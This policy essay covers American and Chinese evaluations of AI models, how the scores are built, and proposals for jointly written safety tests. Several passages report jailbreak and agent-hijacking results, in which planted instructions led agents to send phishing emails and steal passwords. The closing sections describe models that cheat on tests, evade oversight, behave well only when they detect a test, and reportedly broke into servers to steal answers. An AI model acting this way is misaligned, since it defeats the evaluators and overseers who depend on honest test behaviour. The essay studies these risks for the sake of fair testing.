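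CAISI took several steps against bias. It fixed its list of tests in advance, so it could not drop the ones on which V4 did well. It ran V4 with DeepSeek's recommended settings and reproduced DeepSeek's published GPQA score to check that it had set the model up correctly. It also gave every model the same computing budgets and software tools, and weighted all fields equally, as well as all tests within a field.

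These steps would not fully satisfy a distrustful rival. An evaluator can still choose tests because it expects the rival's model to fail them, and unless it publishes the list beforehand, outsiders have to take its word that the list was made before the testing. Reproducing a multiple-choice score also does little to confirm a score on PortBench, where a model works through many steps with software tools and the choice of tools can greatly affect the result. CAISI noted that its SWE-Bench scores tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably for similar reasons.

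### How the scores become one number

CAISI adapted its overall score from *item response theory*, a method that exam designers use to compare students. Each model has an ability, θ, and each task has a difficulty, δ. The chance that the model solves the task is the logistic function of the difference:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time. The fitted abilities and difficulties are those that best match the whole record of successes and failures. For the V4 report, that record covered 35 models and 16 sets of tests, including older ones. CAISI then puts abilities on a scale where each 400-point increase multiplies the odds of success by ten.

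V4 scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1260. The 460-point gap means GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task are about 14 times V4's (10^(460/400)). If V4 solves a task 50% of the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time, and if V4 solves it 10% of the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 61% of the time. Each score has a margin of 28 points either way, so the true factor is probably between 11 and 18. V4 trails Opus 4.6 by only 199 points, a factor of about 3.

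The formula gives each model a single ability score, so it can't represent a model that is better than Opus 4.6 at mathematics and worse at hacking. It averages the two, and the result depends on how much weight each gets.

Converting a gap in points into months requires another choice. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 notes that an analyst can compare a trailing model with the nearest leading model above it, the nearest one below it, or a smooth line through the leaders' scores. Suppose American models scored 700 in January and 900 in July, and a Chinese model scores 850 in October. The Chinese model is three months behind the July model, nine months behind the January one, and four and a half months behind a straight line between them. CAISI drew trend lines, the method scaling01 prefers.

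### What the weights do

A plain average of the percentages is cruder than CAISI's method, but anyone can recalculate it:

| Weighting | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fifth for each field, as CAISI did | 83.1 | 70.7 | 63.1 |
| The same, leaving out PortBench | 83.4 | 72.6 | 66.1 |
| Hacking 60%, other fields 10% each | 77.0 | 58.4 | 47.5 |
| Science and mathematics 50% each | 92.9 | 87.6 | 89.2 |

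CAISI gives each field equal weight, which puts Opus 4.6 nearly 8 points ahead of V4. The lead grows to almost 11 if hacking counts for most of the total, and V4 moves ahead if only science and mathematics count. Equal weighting also means that ARC-AGI-2, the only test in its field, counts three times as much as any one mathematics test. Weighting the fields equally is a reasonable default, but it is still a judgment about how much each field matters.

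Two of the results should make Beijing less suspicious. Leaving out PortBench, the one test that only CAISI holds, barely changes the ranking. And although the choice of weights can decide a close comparison like the one between V4 and Opus 4.6, no set of weights can put V4 ahead of GPT-5.5, because V4 did not beat it on any test.

The overall score is the wrong number for a safety rule. It shows that V4 is eight months behind in the race, and it includes high-school mathematics, which has little to do with danger. A rule about cyberattacks should use the hacking result, where V4 scored 32%, the same as GPT-5.4 mini, a smaller American model. CAISI estimated V4's figure from only some of the tasks, so a regulator would want results from all of them before relying on it.

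### Does agreeing with Beijing make a model unsafe?

The first of these evaluations, in September 2025, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on it were 12 times more likely than those built on the American models to obey malicious instructions planted to divert them from their task. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and stole passwords. Any government could worry about these failings in a model from any country.

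CAISI also counted how often models echoed "inaccurate and misleading" Chinese Communist Party narratives, and found that DeepSeek's did so four times as often as the American ones. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* gives figures for DeepSeek V3.1 of 5% of answers in English and 12% in Chinese, against 2% to 3% for American models, so the gap was wider in Chinese. CAISI later reported that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of the Party's talking points in Chinese and 7% in English. It had expanded the set of questions by then, so these scores are not comparable with the earlier ones.

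This is arguably a safety measure, since a model that millions of people consult could spread a government's falsehoods more cheaply than any broadcaster, and readers may not notice. But the test covers only one government's falsehoods. A model that repeated misleading American claims would get a perfect score, so Beijing can fairly complain that the measure is not origin-neutral.

The results also depend on how the test is run. The testing company Vals AI asked Chinese, American and other models hundreds of political questions about China. *How pro-China are Chinese models?* (Ozerov, 2026) reports that Chinese models sometimes criticised their government, that some American models occasionally repeated official Chinese positions, and that answers shifted with the language and the country the model was told it was working in. Forcing models to answer yes or no sometimes changed the results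 substantially, and models then reasoned more often about which answer the tester expected. Ozerov counted an answer as pro-China if, among other things, it described the Chinese government favourably from a Western liberal-democratic standpoint. The test may help an American company choose a chatbot, but it measures the political opinions that models express.

A neutral version would ask factual questions about several countries' histories and score every model on accuracy. Failing that, a political score should not count toward any total used to decide whether a model is safe. The jailbreak and hijacking results can still count, because scoring them requires no agreement about politics.

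### Kimi K3 and the hacking tests

In July 2026 CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government's testing body, jointly tested Kimi K3 in the days before Moonshot published the model's weights. The main test was ExploitBench, created at Carnegie Mellon University, which gives a model 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine and measures how far it gets in turning them into attacks. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2, from Zhipu (also called Z.ai), scored 24%, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to ThreatCluster's *Scmp Kimi K3 Cyber Capabilities Assessed*.

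The most serious outcome on ExploitBench is arbitrary code execution, where the attacker can run any program on the victim's machine. Kimi K3 achieved it on none of the 41 flaws, while the best American models averaged 20. A model with a 7% chance of success on each flaw would still fail on all 41 about once in 20 runs.

The evaluators also tested Kimi K3 on a simulated company network, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. It reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models and 11 for GLM-5.2. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best models had completed it in six and seven. The network had no defenders and setting off an alarm carried no penalty, so a real company would be harder to break into.

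The evaluators ran only some of their tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model, so Kimi K3's overall cyber score is based on ExploitBench alone. They disclosed this and gave the score a wider margin of error than the others. A rival should expect that openness, but also a fuller test before anyone bases a ban on the result.

The evaluators also switched off the American models' system-level safeguards, the filters around a model that block dangerous requests, to measure the models' full abilities. They left Kimi K3 as it was, and its safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. The comparison of skill looks fair, since filters blocked neither side. But the American scores come from versions the public can't use, so they overstate what a criminal could do with an American subscription. The Chinese model's score may be too low, since attackers can download and retrain the model.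 A rule about criminals should compare the versions they can obtain.

The American models were better at hacking, so a rule triggered by ability alone would apply to them first. But the Chinese models had weaker safeguards. Washington can't cite the American models' ability as evidence that it is winning and then treat the Chinese models' weaker safeguards as the whole danger.

### A referee with a team

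CAISI's neutrality is harder to accept because its instructions are not neutral. When it published the 2025 DeepSeek results, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that "American AI dominates" and called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". It has since been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after Trump's preferred term for AI. Its mandate, set out in CAISSI's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence*, includes evaluating "adversary" systems, guarding against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology, and ensuring "U.S. dominance" of international standards.

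Chinese readers have noticed the mixture of testing and rivalry. The Center for a New American Security, an American think tank, proposed that the Commerce Department publish a security assessment within 72 hours of every major Chinese release. Huxiu's *US Hawks' Report Makes Rare Admission of Losses on Two Fronts* (2026), a Chinese translation of the think tank's report, opens with an editors' note that says such threats ultimately serve to lobby for suppressing China. The deadline is a problem whatever the motive, because the Kimi K3 assessment took a week and still based its main score on one benchmark, and CAISI needed three weeks for its fuller report on GLM-5.2.

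None of this makes the findings wrong. Epoch AI, which is independent of the government, estimates that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. Its comparison of open and closed models puts the best open-weight models four months behind closed ones since January 2026. Caixin Global (2026) reported that Stanford's AI Index found a performance gap of 2.7% between the two countries' best models. A small percentage and a long delay can both be right, because the gap varies by subject. In CAISI's own table, V4 is 2 points behind GPT-5.5 in mathematics and 39 points behind in hacking.

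CAISI has also published results that help the Chinese companies. It found V4 cheaper to run than the comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) called the model probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, and as capable as an American model six months older. It also reported that no publicly known hijacking attack had worked on the model. For the mathematics tests, CAISI used a prompt that Zhipu had supplied, and scores were 5% to 10% lower without it. When CAISI audited its own tests, it found that some American models, but none of DeepSeek's, had passed a few tasks by illegitimate means.

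Chinese developers give outsiders little other evidence of safety. China Economic Review (2026) reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis found published safety results for 31 of 857 releases by nine leading Chinese companies. The companies may have tested the other releases privately, but a foreign regulator can't rely on tests it hasn't seen.

### When the tests come from China

Zhipu's launch of GLM-5.3 in August 2026 is a mirror image of the V4 case. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) reports a headline score of 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding software flaws, just ahead of the 83.8% that Anthropic's Mythos 5 scored at its own launch. Because the scores come from separate launches, different settings could easily explain the 0.7-point gap. SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) notes that GLM-5.3 did worse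 than Western models on other security and coding tests. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses Epoch AI's index to place GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of six or seven months earlier.

Other claims from the launch are easier to check. Zhipu and its Chinese partners said GLM-5.3 had found 2,436 flaws in 269 software projects, and the software's makers can confirm or deny each one. Zhipu also reported that the model had more than doubled its predecessor's score on ExploitBench. Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *Chinese Open AI "GLM-5.3" More Than Doubles Predecessor's Attack-Code Ability* (2026) reports that Japan's AI Safety Institute tested the published weights and also found that the model's ability to write attack code had more than doubled. A sceptic in Washington has more reason to trust confirmation from a third government than anything Zhipu could publish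 itself.

Tests can favor domestic models even when nobody intends them to. *Chinese LLMs Ranked on Preschool Safety and Bias* (Voss, 2026) describes a study in which DeepSeek consistently beat Google's Gemini on tasks from Chinese preschool curricula, while international models did better at multilingual tasks such as translating nursery rhymes. Both results may be accurate, and a regulator could make either company look better by choosing which tasks to count.

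*China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the Chinese authorities began building a safety benchmark that covers data leaks and false answers. American models could take such a test on equal terms. But Chinese law also imposes content rules on AI companies, some of them political, and if the benchmark included those rules, an American model could fail for criticising the Chinese government. Washington would call that censorship and would have the same grounds for refusing the score as Beijing has for refusing CAISI's count of Party narratives.

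## Proposals for writing the tests together

Washington and Beijing can each dismiss a score from the other's laboratory, so several people have proposed sharing the work of testing. The proposals range from one certificate for every model to regular conversations between officials.

### Four proposals

In *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*, MacCarthy (2026) proposed requiring every AI model to earn a safety certificate before release. A neutral technical standards body would write the criteria for three dangers (cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of human control), and authorised auditors would run the tests. To enforce the requirement, the United States would make cloud providers and sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face turn away foreign open-weight models without a certificate.

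Beijing might find much of this acceptable. The three dangers threaten China as much as America, and none of them depends on a model's politics. MacCarthy, who teaches at Georgetown University, also opposes a ban on Chinese models because American companies rely on them. He cites an estimate that Chinese open models account for more than a third of business use on OpenRouter, a service that connects developers to many models. This reliance gives the American government less reason to rig a safety test against Chinese models.

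But the hosting rule undermines the neutral body. MacCarthy describes it as a check that "foreign-origin" open models have passed "specific US safety certifications", so it singles out foreign models and requires an American certificate. He suggests that China could adopt a similar system or "piggy-back" on the American one. He doesn't say who would appoint the standards body, which is the first thing Beijing would ask. A better hosting rule would cover open models from every country and accept the neutral body's certificate wherever the auditor worked.

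Just Security's article proposes that the United States first test Chinese models with its allies, including some outside the existing testing network, such as India, Israel and Taiwan. It would then write standards with American AI developers. Cloud providers and large customers would adopt these voluntarily, and government contracts would later make them binding, as happened with an earlier American standard for protecting sensitive information. Finally, the Commerce Department could use the test results to bar American firms from hosting certain Chinese models or connecting to Chinese servers.

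The proposal for allied testing is more convincing than the proposal for standards, which American developers would help write and their competitors would have to meet. The author also predicts, before anyone has written the standards, that no Chinese model "would come close" to passing. That may be a fair reading of the jailbreak results, but it will look to Beijing as if the outcome was decided in advance.

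The article's plan to "degrade" China's AI developers does more damage. It relies on tighter chip controls, closer coordination among American companies and sanctions for distillation. Some of these measures respond to specific complaints, but none would end once a model met the safety standards. Moonshot could fix every flaw in its next model and still lose access to chips, so a Chinese developer would gain less from meeting the standards.

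A jailbreak test can be accurate even if the government behind it wants to hold back a competitor, but that motive makes it harder to believe the promise that passing will lift the restrictions. Washington could make the promise somewhat more credible by writing into the rule that any model that passes is exempt from the safety restrictions, and by justifying chip controls separately, with their own evidence.

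Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, asks for much less. Under what he calls "AI safety in parallel", each country would write its own rules, test its own models, and compare methods with the other. They might discuss how to test whether a model can design a new pathogen or evade human control. Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, thinks binding, enforceable agreements are probably impossible for now and treats them as a bonus. He would walk away if Beijing offered safety measures in exchange for looser chip controls.

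Sheehan's plan doesn't require trust. The Americans can't take Chinese officials' word that they take a danger seriously, but after a few hours of technical discussion they can often tell whether anyone has worked on the problem. That is useful because governments that know nothing about a rival's testing will assume the worst. But the Chinese officials could understand a danger well and still let a company skip the test. Sheehan concedes that discussion doesn't guarantee action and that his approach may prove insufficient.

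The only plan with official backing is the vaguest. In May 2026 the US and Chinese governments were discussing a protocol on best practices to keep criminals and other non-state actors from exploiting the most powerful models (Lawder 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). The exchange of testing practices that Bessent described in November, as reported in The Straits Times, was no more specific. He did not say who would write the criteria or run the tests, or what would happen to a model that failed. Washington gives up almost nothing by making this offer, so Beijing can infer little from it.

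| Proposal | Who writes the criteria | Who runs the tests | What follows a fail | Why a rival might doubt it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MacCarthy's certificate | A neutral standards body | Authorised auditors | American sites refuse to host the model | The hosting rule covers foreign models and asks for a US certificate |
| Just Security's sequence | The US government with American developers | American and allied institutes | American firms may not host the model or connect to it | The author wants to weaken Chinese developers whatever their scores |
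| Sheehan's safety in parallel | Each government for itself | Each country at home | Whatever domestic law provides | Neither government can confirm that the other acts on its results |
| Bessent's exchange of practice | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | It contains no commitment to test anything |

MacCarthy's proposal comes closest to a test both governments could accept, but experts whom Washington and Beijing both regard as neutral may be hard to find. The alternative is to let both sides write the test and rely on each to watch the other.

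### What rivals can share

Rivals who write tests together reveal some of what they know to each other. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) examined this problem for four areas of research in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* They considered whether cooperation would advance the most powerful AI systems generally, help a rival catch up, expose secrets, or give a rival an opening for sabotage.

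| Area | Example | Main worry |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Confirming how much computation a developer used | Inspectors learn about a data centre's equipment and security |
| Protocols | A common definition of an AI incident | Governments steer the wording to suit their own companies |
| Infrastructure | A shared computing cluster for safety research | A partner uses it to build something harmful, or tampers with it |
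| Evaluations | A shared test of hacking ability | The test shows a rival how to get more out of its own model |

They judged verification and protocols easier for rivals to cooperate on than infrastructure and evaluations, but they did not think governments should avoid the harder two.

Evaluations are sensitive mainly because of *elicitation*, the methods testers use to get a model's best performance. For example, telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its results on many tasks. An evaluator who shares such a method with a rival also improves the rival's models. A good test of a dangerous ability also gives anyone trying to build that ability a way to measure their progress, and a hacking test may reveal which weaknesses a government is worried about.

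Bucknall and colleagues thought that writing test questions together carried limited risk, but that joint testing exercises might require access to a partner's systems and models. This suggests that the United States and China should exchange test questions without giving each other that access.

The paper also suggests starting with harmless subjects, such as a model's tendency to produce false or biased content. That would be a poor start for the Chinese and American governments, because they disagree about which political claims are false. They agree on subjects such as biological weapons, but test questions about those might help an attacker. A first joint test needs a harm that is not politically disputed and can be tested without secret information. Online fraud and hijacked AI agents both qualify, since criminals steal from both Chinese and American bank accounts and a test can use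 invented customers and fake websites.

### Joint testing without China

Ten governments already test models together through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States, and China is not among them. The members founded it in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and renamed it after a 2025 meeting in San Diego, where the United Kingdom became coordinator (UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*).

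The Network's first exercise showed how easily testers can get different results by accident. American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the same open model, Meta's Llama-3.1 405B, on the same primary-school maths problems. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) reported that their scores differed by more than 5 percentage points. After sharing code and records, the three teams traced the gap to how they extracted the model's final answers and how much output they allowed. Singapore's score then rose from 89.9% to 96.2%, against 96.4% for the Americans and 94.8% for the British.

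On a reading test, the teams' scores differed because of deliberate choices. The American team let the model reason in steps, spent extra time improving its instructions, and reported 82.7. The Singaporean and British teams gave basic instructions and got 77.5 and 73.3. These were friendly governments with no stake in the result. If Chinese and American laboratories had produced the same gaps, each would probably have accused the other of cheating. The three teams discussed registering their plans in advance to avoid such differences.

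A second exercise tested whether models follow safety rules in different languages (Australia's Department of Industry, *Improving international testing of foundation AI models*, 2025). The third tested AI agents and is the best precedent for a joint US-China test. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes its 158 tasks, half about fraud and half about leaks of sensitive information. Most came from public collections, but Kenya wrote ten of the fraud tasks. Some tasks asked the agent to do something criminal. In others, the request was innocent, but a file contained a hidden instruction to send the user's money or data elsewhere.

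The teams ran the tasks in nine languages, including Mandarin, and native speakers checked the translations. Two other AI models graded the answers, then people did, so the teams could count how often the graders disagreed. The EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran a separate set of cybersecurity tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). The United States is not among the participants listed for the second or third exercise, so one of the two governments that would have to write a joint test has less recent practice than participants such as Kenya.

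In July 2026, twenty months after its founding, the Network completed its first guide to good practice, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (NAAIMES, 2026). It tells evaluators to decide what they are measuring before they choose or run a test, and to score every model's answers by the same criteria. They may prompt models differently to see each one's best work, but should record every change to the prompts and the reason for it. A joint test could copy all of this. But the guide doesn't cover jailbreak testing, and it refers readers elsewhere for the special problems of testing agents. Jailbreaks and agents were two of the main areas in which the American government found DeepSeek's models deficient.

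China's nearest equivalent to the other countries' institutes is the China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in February 2025. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety*, found that its main job was to represent China abroad and that it did not seem designed to test models itself. Some of its members do test models, including the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and a research academy under the industry ministry, though Singer and colleagues found the quality of this work sometimes unclear. Any of the three could run a joint test in China, but the US government would want to see its methods first.

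China is also building its own organisation, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), through which Xi Jinping promised in Shanghai on 17 July 2026 to cooperate with Africa, Latin America and South-East Asia. Chatham House described WAICO as an attempt to counterbalance the United States in shaping global norms, and argued that both powers were more concerned with who may have AI models than with what the models do. Its account mentions no shared tests. WAICO may give poorer countries a greater say in how the world governs AI, but so far it gives neither the United States nor China a way to check the other's models. If it later adopts its own tests, a developer could pass in one group of countries and fail in the other. Countries that work with both groups might then be useful go-betweens.

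### A test with two authors

A joint test would need regular meetings between technical officials. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, propose a standing forum modelled on the talks the two militaries hold about encounters at sea. Its first function would be to agree on definitions of AI risks and incidents. They argue that such forums last when the meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides get something practical from attending. A test of fraud and hijacking would suit a forum like that. It could work as follows:

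1. The governments agree on the harm and on what counts as safe behaviour. An agent passes a task if it refuses to commit fraud, or if it finishes an innocent job while ignoring a planted instruction. Refusing the innocent job counts as a fail, so a model can't pass by refusing everything.
2. They set the pass mark before anyone sees a result, say 85% of tasks handled safely. They also fix the scoring rules, the length of output allowed and the consequence of failing, which is the same for both countries' developers. For example, a model that fails may not go on sale, or have its weights published, until it passes a retest.
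3. Each side writes 1,000 tasks in both English and Chinese.
4. Each side seals its tasks by publishing a *hash* of every one. A hash is a short code that a computer calculates from a file. Changing a single comma changes the code, and nobody can feasibly work backwards from the code to the file.
5. Developers submit their models. Only then do the two sides draw 200 tasks at random from each half.
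6. Laboratories in both countries run all 400 tasks on every model and score the answers separately.
7. They publish the scores for each half, the tasks used and every disagreement they could not settle.

The seal stops either side from swapping its tasks after learning which models will take the test. Once a task is drawn, anyone can recalculate its hash and confirm that it is the one the author sealed. Each side should add a long random number to every task before hashing it, so that a rival can't guess the wording of a short task and check the guess against the published list. Because every task has its own hash, the tasks that aren't drawn stay secret. At 400 a round, the pool of 2,000 would last five rounds.

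The draw needs similar care, since neither government would let the other run it alone. Each could choose a secret number, publish its hash, and then reveal the number. A computer adds the two numbers and uses the total to select the tasks. If at least one side picked its number at random, the total is random too. A side that refuses to reveal its number, perhaps because it has worked out that the draw would go against it, should forfeit the round.

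Step 6 is simple for open-weight models, because both laboratories can download them. American companies won't send secret weights to Beijing, so the Chinese laboratory would have to test those models over the internet. The company could then see the tasks as they arrived, which is another reason to use each one only once. Both governments would also need inspections to prove that the model a company submits is the one it later sells.

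### What happens to the bias

Suppose an American and a Chinese model would each handle 80% of tasks safely on a fair test, so both should fail at a pass mark of 85%. Now suppose each side's tasks favour its own model by 10 points, perhaps because its test writers used a style that their own companies use in training. The upper half of the table shows the result. In the lower half, the Chinese tasks favour the Chinese model by only 4 points.

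| | American tasks | Chinese tasks | Mixed set |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Equal bias** | | | |
| American model | 90% | 80% | 85% |
| Chinese model | 80% | 90% | 85% |
| **Unequal bias** | | | |
| American model | 90% | 80% | 85% |
| Chinese model | 80% | 84% | 82% |

With equal bias, the mixed set correctly shows that the models are equally safe. With unequal bias, the American model scores 3 points higher. In general, the false lead is half the difference between the two biases, here (10 − 4) ÷ 2 = 3. A 3-point lead is much smaller than the 10-point lead on the American tasks alone, but it is enough to pass the American model and fail an equally safe Chinese one.

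The two governments can't correct for this because they don't know the true scores, so they can't tell whose tasks are more biased. But they can estimate a range for the true gap. The American tasks put the American model 10 points ahead, and the Chinese tasks put it 4 points behind. As long as neither side's tasks favour its rival, the true gap is between those two figures. The laboratories should therefore publish the scores for each half separately. If the two halves give similar results, neither side has much reason to complain. If the results are far apart, a third set of tasks from a country such as Singapore could help show which half is the outlier, though those tasks may be biased too.

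The table also shows that with equal bias, both models pass although neither should, because each gets 5 points of help from its own country's tasks. The mixed set removes the unfairness between the rivals but not the leniency towards both, so comparing the two models would miss this weakness.

One remedy would be to judge each model only on the tasks its rival wrote, which would give 80% for both models in either half of the table. But each government would be tempted to write impossible tasks. In the mixed set, a government that did this would make its own model fail too, unless it could find tasks that only the other model fails. It would be safer to keep the mixed set for the verdict and order a second draw for any model that scores below the mark on its rival's half. In the table, that would send every model that passed back for more testing.

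Scores also vary by chance. A model that handles 80% of tasks safely will usually score between 76% and 84% on a random set of 400, so a 3-point gap could easily be luck. Halving that range would take 1,600 tasks, most of the pool. The governments could use fewer tasks by drawing a second 400 only for models that score within 4 points of the mark.

### Dangerous questions

Rivals should not write tests together on some subjects, because the tests themselves can leak dangerous knowledge. No government should send a rival 1,000 tasks about making viruses deadlier, and publishing them afterwards would be worse. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that even within the ten-member Network, Canada's institute has argued for withholding dangerous test material while being open about an evaluation's purpose and methods.

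For these subjects, each side could keep its test secret and still show that it works. Each side's laboratory would run its own test on the same ten open-weight models and name the three most dangerous. Laboratories choosing at random would have only a 1 in 120 chance of naming the same three, so a match would suggest that both tests measure something real. The ten models should be about equally capable overall, or the laboratories might agree by naming the three most capable. After a match, each government would at least know that the other has a working test, though not that the other's laboratory would report honestly on its own country's models.

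As a rule of thumb for what to exchange, Sheehan would want even an adversary to have a technique that makes a model 25% safer and 2% more capable. A method for spotting planted instructions probably qualifies, but a trick for getting better attack code out of a model does not, even if testers find it useful.

### Models that recognise the test

Sealing the tasks stops people from cheating, but the models may also cheat. Singer and colleagues noted that AI developers had reported models deceiving people to reach a goal, pretending to share human values, or getting around the oversight meant to keep them safe. According to Chatham House, UK AISI research published in July 2026 found that every model tested would sometimes cheat to achieve an objective. That same month, OpenAI models reportedly broke into Hugging Face's servers to steal the answers to the test they were taking. The answers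 to a joint test should therefore stay on machines that the tested models cannot reach.

A model that recognises a test can also behave well only during the test. The Network's third exercise used simulated tools, which kept the tests from causing real harm but made them less realistic. An agent might refuse to steal from a bank's website because it notices that the site is fake.

Test writers from the two countries could write some tasks in two versions, one that looks like an exam and one that reads like an ordinary office request. Suppose a model handles 92% of the first kind safely and 74% of the second. The 74% should count rather than the 83% average, because it is closer to how the model will behave with customers. The 18-point gap is also worth publishing, because it suggests that the model changes its behaviour when it suspects a test. Writing the tests together may help, since a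 developer that has trained its model on one country's style of exam would still face the other's.

None of this catches a model that recognises both versions as tests. A fail is therefore stronger evidence than a pass. A model that empties a simulated customer's account has shown that it will do so, while a model that refuses may have refused only because it knew it was being watched. The certificate should say "no unsafe behaviour above the agreed rate on these tasks" and avoid the word "safe".

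### Agreement on the weakest standard

Both governments want their own companies to pass, so they share an interest in an easy test. If Washington wants a pass mark of 95% and Beijing will accept no more than 80%, any agreement is likely to end up nearer 80%. The positions could just as easily be reversed, given that Trump told other leaders in November that he opposed global AI regulation. Setting the mark before the results come in helps only a little, since each government can run its own trial beforehand to see how its companies would score.

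Politics can also weaken a standard after the governments agree on it. Bucknall and colleagues point out that states and companies often use international standard-setting to advance their own interests, and that Chinese firms have benefited from telecoms standards that Chinese representatives pushed through. They think such misuse is the exception and that the most influential bodies still work well.

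The best protection is to make the joint mark a minimum. Either government could demand 95% at home, as long as it applied the same figure to its own developers and published a risk assessment to justify it. The laboratories would publish full scores, not only passes and fails, so a hospital or bank could refuse a model that passed with only 86%. The pass mark could also rise by a fixed amount each year unless both governments voted to stop it, so a government that wanted to keep the test easy would have to persuade the other. A low minimum might still give false comfort. But Chinese companies publish few test results and the United States has no federal testing requirement, so even an 80% mark would require testing that many developers in both countries can now skip.

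## Lessons from arms control on inspecting without exposing secrets

A joint test means little if a company submits one model and sells another. To rule that out, the United States and China would each have to let the other's inspectors near its companies' computers, where they could also learn secrets worth stealing. Arms-control negotiators have worked on this problem since the 1950s, with some success.

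### Why an honest government may refuse inspectors

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismographs could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so enforcing the ban would require visits to suspicious sites. Washington wanted seven visits a year and Moscow offered three, partly because each visit was also a chance to spy. According to *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), each number reflected how much doubt a government would tolerate rather than the science. The treaty signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

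Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this trade-off is the main obstacle to arms control. Inspections must reveal enough to make cheating a bad bet, but not so much that the inspecting side would do better to use what it learns in an attack or an arms race. Leaving out a discount for future gains, their condition for deterring secret cheating is:

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

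λ is the chance that a secret weapons programme succeeds before anyone reacts, τ is the chance that monitoring catches a programme that hasn't yet succeeded, and S is the most the other side can offer for compliance. G is the gain from a successful programme and k is its cost. The left side is a cheater's expected loss, and the right side is its expected gain.

Suppose S is 10, G is 70, k is 1 and λ is 10%. Monitoring must then catch at least 56% of attempts. If inspections that catch more than 40% would also expose enough to make an attack tempting, no deal is possible. If a better procedure raised that limit to 70%, any detection rate between 56% and 70% would work.

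Coe and Vaynman test the idea on the period between the world wars, the Cold War, and Iraq in the 1990s. Between the wars, the great powers limited battleships, which spies could easily count in the dockyards. They failed to agree on limits for armies and aircraft, which would have required inspections. Britain opposed inspections because they would have revealed how few weapons it had, which one minister called the "bareness of the cupboard". During the Cold War, talks on freezing missile numbers failed in 1964, but similar talks succeeded once satellites made it possible to count the silos.

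The arms races in these cases account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries, but better inspections would not have saved all of it, because they make some deals possible without making governments want them. *Why Arms Control Must Fail* (Trachtenberg, 2025) argues that arms control fails because China and Russia want to overturn the order that the United States defends. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer, 2018) points out that governments also negotiate to gain an advantage. Coe and Vaynman could reply that even enemies save money by avoiding a race. But Japan and Germany abandoned the naval limits in the 1930s, although everyone could check them.

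### The factory gate at Votkinsk

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Many travelled on trucks that could evade satellites, so the treaty needed inspectors. The United States first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", but dropped the idea after realising that Soviet inspectors could enter American plants that held secret stealth and radar technology.

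The final INF Treaty gave each side the right to make 20 short-notice inspections a year for three years, 15 a year for the next five and 10 a year for the last five, according to the State Department's *Fact Sheet* (2001). Counting every type of inspection, the American envoy reported that the United States carried out 540 and the Soviet Union and its successor states 311 (International Information Programs, *U.S. Envoy Welcomes Conclusion of INF Treaty Inspections*, 2001). The United States carried out more mainly because it had 133 sites to check, while the Soviets had 31.

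The hardest site to inspect was Votkinsk, a Soviet factory that had assembled the banned SS-20 missile and still assembled the SS-25, which the INF Treaty allowed. The missiles had similar first stages and travelled in similar rail cars. The official history in the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections* explains how the Americans told them apart without entering the factory. Up to 30 inspectors watched the exits day and night and patrolled the perimeter. They weighed or measured large vehicles and X-rayed the rail cars to find the length and diameter of the missile inside. The SS-20's second stage was 2.87 metres long, and the SS-25's was 3.07 metres. Eight times a year, the inspectors could also choose a missile canister and have the Soviets open it.

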